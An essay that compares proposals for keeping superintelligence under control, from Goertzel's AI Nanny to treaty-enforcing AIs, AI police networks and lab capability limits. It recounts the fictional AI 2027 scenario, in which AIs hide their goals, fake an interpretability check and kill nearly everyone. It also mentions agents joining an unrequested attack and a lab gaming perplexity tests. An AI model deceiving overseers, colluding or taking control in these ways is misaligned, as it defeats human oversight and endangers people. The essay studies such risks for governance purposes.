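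Goertzel offers governments help in abolishing disease and shortages in return for giving up power to the Nanny. This would most benefit poor countries, which also have the least power to lose. He also suggests that an open, international and democratic community could develop the Nanny. That would make a secret override less likely, but anyone who can study the full design may also be able to build a rival.

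Muehlhauser and Salamon raise a more basic objection, that building a safe Nanny would require solving nearly all the problems of building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel had heard the stronger claim that a Nanny would be *harder* to build than a safe superintelligence, and found it wholly implausible. A self-improving AI has to keep its goals intact every time it rewrites itself, and its makers cannot fully predict something far more intelligent than they are. The Nanny would largely avoid these difficulties because it would not radically change itself.

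That answers the stronger claim but not Muehlhauser and Salamon's, because the Nanny's makers still need a way to confirm that it has the right goals. The Nanny will have to apply phrases such as "a strong majority" to cases nobody foresaw. Goertzel would make it open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals, but he admits that it could misread that instruction too. An AI that controls the world's robots could do irreversible harm through any of these mistakes, without becoming more intelligent.

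Goertzel also expected the first advanced AI systems to have explicit goals that programmers could write down. He conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if its designers poorly understood how it worked. That objection is stronger now than it was in 2011, because developers of today's leading models train large neural networks and infer the models' goals mostly from their behaviour.

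Turchin and colleagues suggest a less capable Nanny that would rely on a huge store of data and recorded solutions. They think it would probably be rather safe, because being made of many opaque neural networks would make it hard for the AI to improve itself, and its size would keep it from escaping onto the internet. But the networks would also be opaque to inspectors, so rival governments would have no way to verify its goals.

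### Goertzel in 2026

Goertzel now promotes almost the opposite of a single guardian. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he argues for advanced AI that runs on a worldwide network of computers with no central owner. He believes that Hyperon, the system his team is developing, will not need giant data centres. If he is right, governments will have no large installations to watch, and nobody will be able to enforce a pause, short of what he calls an "extreme global fascist regime". In 2011 he also believed that nobody could halt technology, but he concluded then that the world needed a Nanny.

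The network is supposed to be safe because its power comes from its shared knowledge, trading partners and reputation system. Someone who copied the software and ran it alone would lose all three, so the network should stay ahead of any breakaway copy. People could inspect its reasoning, and its participants would govern it together under constitutional limits.

Under this design, nobody would forbid the mid-sized state's training run. The network could only try to stay ahead of the resulting AI and defend people against it. Goertzel acknowledges that an attacker needs an advantage in only one field. An AI a tenth as intelligent as the network might be able to design a plague, which nobody could recall after its release. A determined state might also reproduce enough of the network's advantages outside it. Rich participants might take control of the network's government, a problem he says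 his team has not solved.

He is building the system he recommends, and he claims only that his team may soon have systems that outperform the big companies' models. The system's great attraction is that nobody would have to accept a ruler. But it would expose everyone to more risk from their neighbours, which people who fear engineered viruses may find no easier to accept.

### An AI that watches over a treaty

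A supervisory AI could instead have the narrower job of checking that countries keep an agreement. Human inspectors have done this for arms agreements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, as Uppsala University (2026) recounts. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and the arrangement lasted thirteen years.

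Human inspectors learn secrets as well as checking for violations, which was one reason the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. An AI could in principle examine every chip and line of code, report only whether the site had broken the rules, then erase what it had seen. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered how states might control machines that improve themselves too fast for humans to supervise, and one of his ideas was to use trustworthy AIs as inspectors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. With a good AI inspector, states might therefore accept some treaties they would otherwise refuse, but each government would first have to be sure that no other government had secretly made the inspector loyal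 to itself.

The inspector must also detect a breach soon enough for the discovery to be useful, as an essay in War on the Rocks stresses. If the inspector has a 1% chance each day of finding the hidden building, a 90-day run has a 40% chance of finishing undetected, since 0.99⁹⁰ is about 0.40. To catch 95% of such runs, the inspector needs a daily chance of about 3.3%. But if governments then spend 60 days deciding what to do, the inspector must find the building in the first 30 days, and the chance of that is only 63%. The essay envisages the parties agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will happen after one, which would save some of that time.

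An AI that could also enforce the treaty, for instance by disabling the chips itself, would save more time. It would be a supervisory AI with a single law to enforce. The mid-sized state would object that foreigners had put a machine above its government. Other countries of its size might sympathise, especially if the superpowers had written the law.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how a treaty AI could go wrong. After a frightening arms build-up, the United States and China agree to replace their superintelligences with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose intended goal is for both countries and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch as the Americans replace their chips. But the two old AIs proposed the deal and helped design Consensus-1, and both secretly have goals of their own. Consensus-1 is a compromise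 between those goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

The story is fiction, so it cannot show how likely such a betrayal is. It does identify a condition for a safe treaty AI: humans must be able to check it without relying on the AIs that helped design it. Earlier in the story, the American AI builds a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test but falsely reports that the American AI's own thoughts are harmless.

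Public trust would be no substitute for such a check. In the scenario, people grow more confident in Consensus-1 with every week that nothing bad happens, but a hostile AI waiting for the right moment behaves just as well as a friendly one. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is hostile and patient enough to wait several years has no reason to lower that figure after a quiet first year.

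The scenario is also pessimistic about when leaders would accept a treaty. In August 2027, American diplomats consider arms control and note that major data centres are "hard to miss". China later offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the American company's leaders ask the president why he should stop while he is winning, and he agrees. The two countries make their deal only in 2029, when both have armies of new weapons and the AIs are beyond human control. Real leaders might be wiser, but a country that expects to win has a reason to put off negotiating.

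### Many AIs that police one another

Turchin and colleagues describe a world in which many superhuman AIs with different goals negotiate, trade and jointly prevent any AI from growing without limit. They call this a "Multipolar Singleton", because the AIs' cooperation would amount to a single world order. They compare the AIs' joint police force to an immune system that attacks cancerous cells. The variety of goals would also protect people against a mistake in any one AI's goals, although some AIs might have goals that are bad for humans.

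This could appeal to governments, since each of the larger ones might have its own AI among the police. The AIs might discover the mid-sized state's project from its purchases, or because its scientists suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb after noticing that their papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals.

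The AIs acting as police would have to act before a new AI outgrew them. Suppose the new AI starts level with each of 20 police AIs and doubles its power every month, while the others stay as they are. It matches all 20 combined after 4.3 months. Against 100 it needs 6.6 months, so having five times as many police gains only 2.3 months. Letting the police grow helps more. If 20 police AIs double their power every two months, the newcomer needs 8.6 months to match them. But this system requires the police to limit their own growth, which gives an advantage to anyone who breaks the limit. The newcomer may not have to catch up at all. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that one dangerous AI could quickly kill everybody with a virus or a very large nuclear bomb.

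With only two or three powerful AIs, the state might also find a protector among them, as some governments now do among their allies on the Security Council. A larger group would be harder for one ally to block, but its members might work together against humans. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs cooperate because neither wants to fight the other. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for. Those agents came from one company, and AIs from rival countries might cooperate less readily, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

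*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, argues that if many people control AIs that can improve themselves, the first to attack will probably win. It adds that the attacker is likely to be one of the worst of these people, because decent ones would hesitate to risk mass destruction. The essay suggests that humanity could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a handful of such AIs. It expresses the hope that the first governments to have them will ban everyone else from building more, share the benefits widely, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

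That would again put a small group in charge of the world. One reader of the essay points out that an AI that blocks dangerous projects is a welcome defence if humanity supports it, but would come into conflict with humanity otherwise. A reader describes a similar development in a comment on a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American companies are only a month behind the leader. In the comment, Consensus-1 rules the Earth. It uses robotic police to limit one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and the rest goes to companies and people. The rivals no longer police one another in that version, because a supervisor polices them all.

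### Improving civilisation without replacing it

Peterson and colleagues reject the search for a good ruler. Citing the philosopher Karl Popper, they write that political philosophy advanced once people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. They regard civilisation as a superintelligence because its people, firms and machines together solve problems that no individual could. Civilisation has no overall goal. But because people usually make voluntary deals only if they expect to benefit, it tends, imperfectly, to change in ways that leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

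Peterson and colleagues conclude that no designed set of goals would clearly serve people better, and that "no replacement for civilization's dynamics is likely to be adopted anyway". If adoption means voluntary agreement, the history of the Baruch Plan supports them. But the prediction does not cover a system that somebody imposes, and they think a sudden takeover by one AI is more likely than a gradual rise of many. They answer that people who knew how to give such an AI the right goal would also know enough to prevent it from taking over, and should instead release many AIs that serve different owners and check one another. This is good advice for a group that controls the first powerful AI and wants to share it, but it does not address the next group, which may not want to share.

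Peterson and colleagues propose a network of automatic monitors that watch one another as well as everyone else. Such a network might detect the mid-sized state's project and stop any attack that came from it. They say it would have "an effective monopoly of force", which it would use to enforce rules against coercion and take immediate physical action against any monitor that malfunctioned. A government could capture a central AI more easily than thousands of independent monitors, so this design reduces the fear of a coup. But the network would still have power over every state, so people who object to a Sysop because nobody could resist it would object to the network for much the same reason.

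The network would also be hard to launch. Its designers would publish their work, and all the parties would have to switch it on at the same time. Whoever was ready first would be tempted to attack before the others were protected, and the others, fearing this, might attack even earlier. Peterson and colleagues say they see no simple answer.

The monitors would also need secure computers. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but people have built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on insecure foundations and do not want to start again. Peterson and colleagues expect that even after a disastrous cyberattack, companies would spend more on familiar methods that don't work. A design with no ruler can therefore still fail if too few people adopt it.

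Civilisation might also stop serving people once AIs do most of its work. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the hope that AIs would respect human property because they gain from trade, and cite British horses as a warning. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had made their labour worth less than their feed. To address the economic problem, Peterson and colleagues suggest giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, though these would be valuable only as long as the AIs respected them.

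### A treaty against superintelligence

People who dislike every kind of supervisor can try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would in the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until developers could proceed without the risks of extinction, war and misuse.

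Kokotajlo now supports a slower race rather than a complete halt, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under his plan, the United States and China would make a verified agreement that prohibited AI systems from driving very rapid progress in AI research, and the research would be fully transparent. He hopes this would delay superintelligence until about 2040.

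Governments should find either plan easier to accept than an AI Nanny, because humans would make the decisions and a country could try to renegotiate or leave. But somebody would still have to deal with the mid-sized state. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work inside laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware. A forbidden run may be almost impossible to hide from them at a data centre they know about, but this state has not told them about its building. They would have to notice that 8,000 chips were missing from the register, and the chips may never have been on it, since the state could have bought them before tracking began.

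If the inspectors find the building, the coalition has to decide how far to go. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty of this kind, Scher considers sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure, and acknowledges that inspectors may have trouble telling dangerous AI work from harmless work. The state could say it was training a medical model, and its neighbours might believe it. To them, an air strike would look like two superpowers bombing a smaller country for trying to catch up. Goertzel similarly argues that under any pause, a rich country with the strongest army would be asking poorer ones to give up something that was making them richer.

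Many of the same governments would therefore also have to accept a treaty against superintelligence. Such a treaty differs from a supervisory AI mainly in how much it has to control, and this difference shrinks as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. In 2011, Goertzel doubted that governments could enforce a ban on selected dangerous technologies without some form of AI Nanny. He may be right if the hardware requirements fall far enough, and the treaty's supporters would then have to choose between a supervisory AI and the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

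Inspection also cannot make governments want a treaty, as the essay in War on the Rocks points out. Scher and colleagues' plan depends on the United States and China fearing superintelligence more than losing the race to build it.

### Limits on AI ability

AI labs could instead agree on a series of limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. AI progress could then continue, and the labs could begin without waiting for governments to sign a treaty.

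The labs would need a way to measure intelligence. One possibility is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a probability of one-eighth to each word that comes next, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives those words a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the geometric mean of their reciprocals. Using perplexity has the advantage of turning a vague idea of intelligence into a number that labs can compare.

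However, perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and it is easy to game. For example, a lab could halve the probability its model gives to every correct word and spread the difference over wrong ones. Measured perplexity would double, and the lab could remove the distortion after the test. A limit on perplexity could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A model can become much better at research or hacking this way without predicting ordinary text any better.

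A better measure might answer these objections, but someone would still have to test each company's best models, including any it has not announced, and decide whether its safeguards are adequate. If the labs judged one another, each would have a reason to hold its rivals back, or they might all quietly agree to be lenient. A government could do the job within its own borders, but then foreign companies would want to know who was testing their American competitors.

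The limits would not restrict the mid-sized state's run, because the state is not one of the labs and has promised them nothing. If its AI turned out well, the labs might decide that limiting themselves was pointless and stop doing it. To prevent that, governments would have to extend the limits to everyone, which would require the same inspectors and penalties as a treaty.

### When the offender is a superpower

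| Design | What it may forbid | Who can stop it | Whether it ends | Whether a state can leave | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Any technology that threatens its work | Probably nobody | Within 200 years, by handing over to a smarter AI | No | The poor and the sick |
| Treaty-enforcing AI | Breaches of the treaty | The founding states, if they keep a means of doing so | When the treaty says | Only if the treaty allows it | The states that write the treaty |
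| Many AIs policing one another | Unlimited growth by any AI | The other AIs | No fixed end | Hardly | The owners of the AIs |
| Network of monitors | Coercion | No single party | No fixed end | No | People whose rights the AIs respect |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Large training runs and dangerous research | Member governments | When AI is safe enough, or after a set delay | Yes, at the risk of sanctions or attack | Everyone, if superintelligence would be a disaster |
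| Limits among labs | Models above an agreed ability | Any leading lab, by withdrawing | The limits rise as safeguards improve | States never join; labs can leave | The leading labs |

Most of these designs look weaker if the secret run takes place in the United States or China. Other countries are unlikely to bomb a nuclear power's data centre to enforce a treaty. If a treaty AI's founders can switch it off, they will probably do so when it tries to punish one of them. If many AIs enforce the rules together, one of the enforcers would be the offender's own AI. The AI Nanny and the network of monitors might be strong enough to act, but that strength would make them the designs a superpower is least likely to let anyone install.

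Superpowers have sometimes accepted limits without any authority above them. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The Americans let Soviet inspectors monitor a factory in Utah because American inspectors were monitoring one in Votkinsk, Russia. Either country could withdraw, and the United States did in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned.

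A similar bargain over AI would be more fragile. A country that has destroyed its missiles needs years to replace them, so if it leaves the treaty, the other side has time to respond. A country that leaves an AI treaty with its data centres intact could restart a forbidden training run the same day. To get as much warning, both superpowers would have to dismantle many of their data centres or put the chips where neither could quickly take them back.
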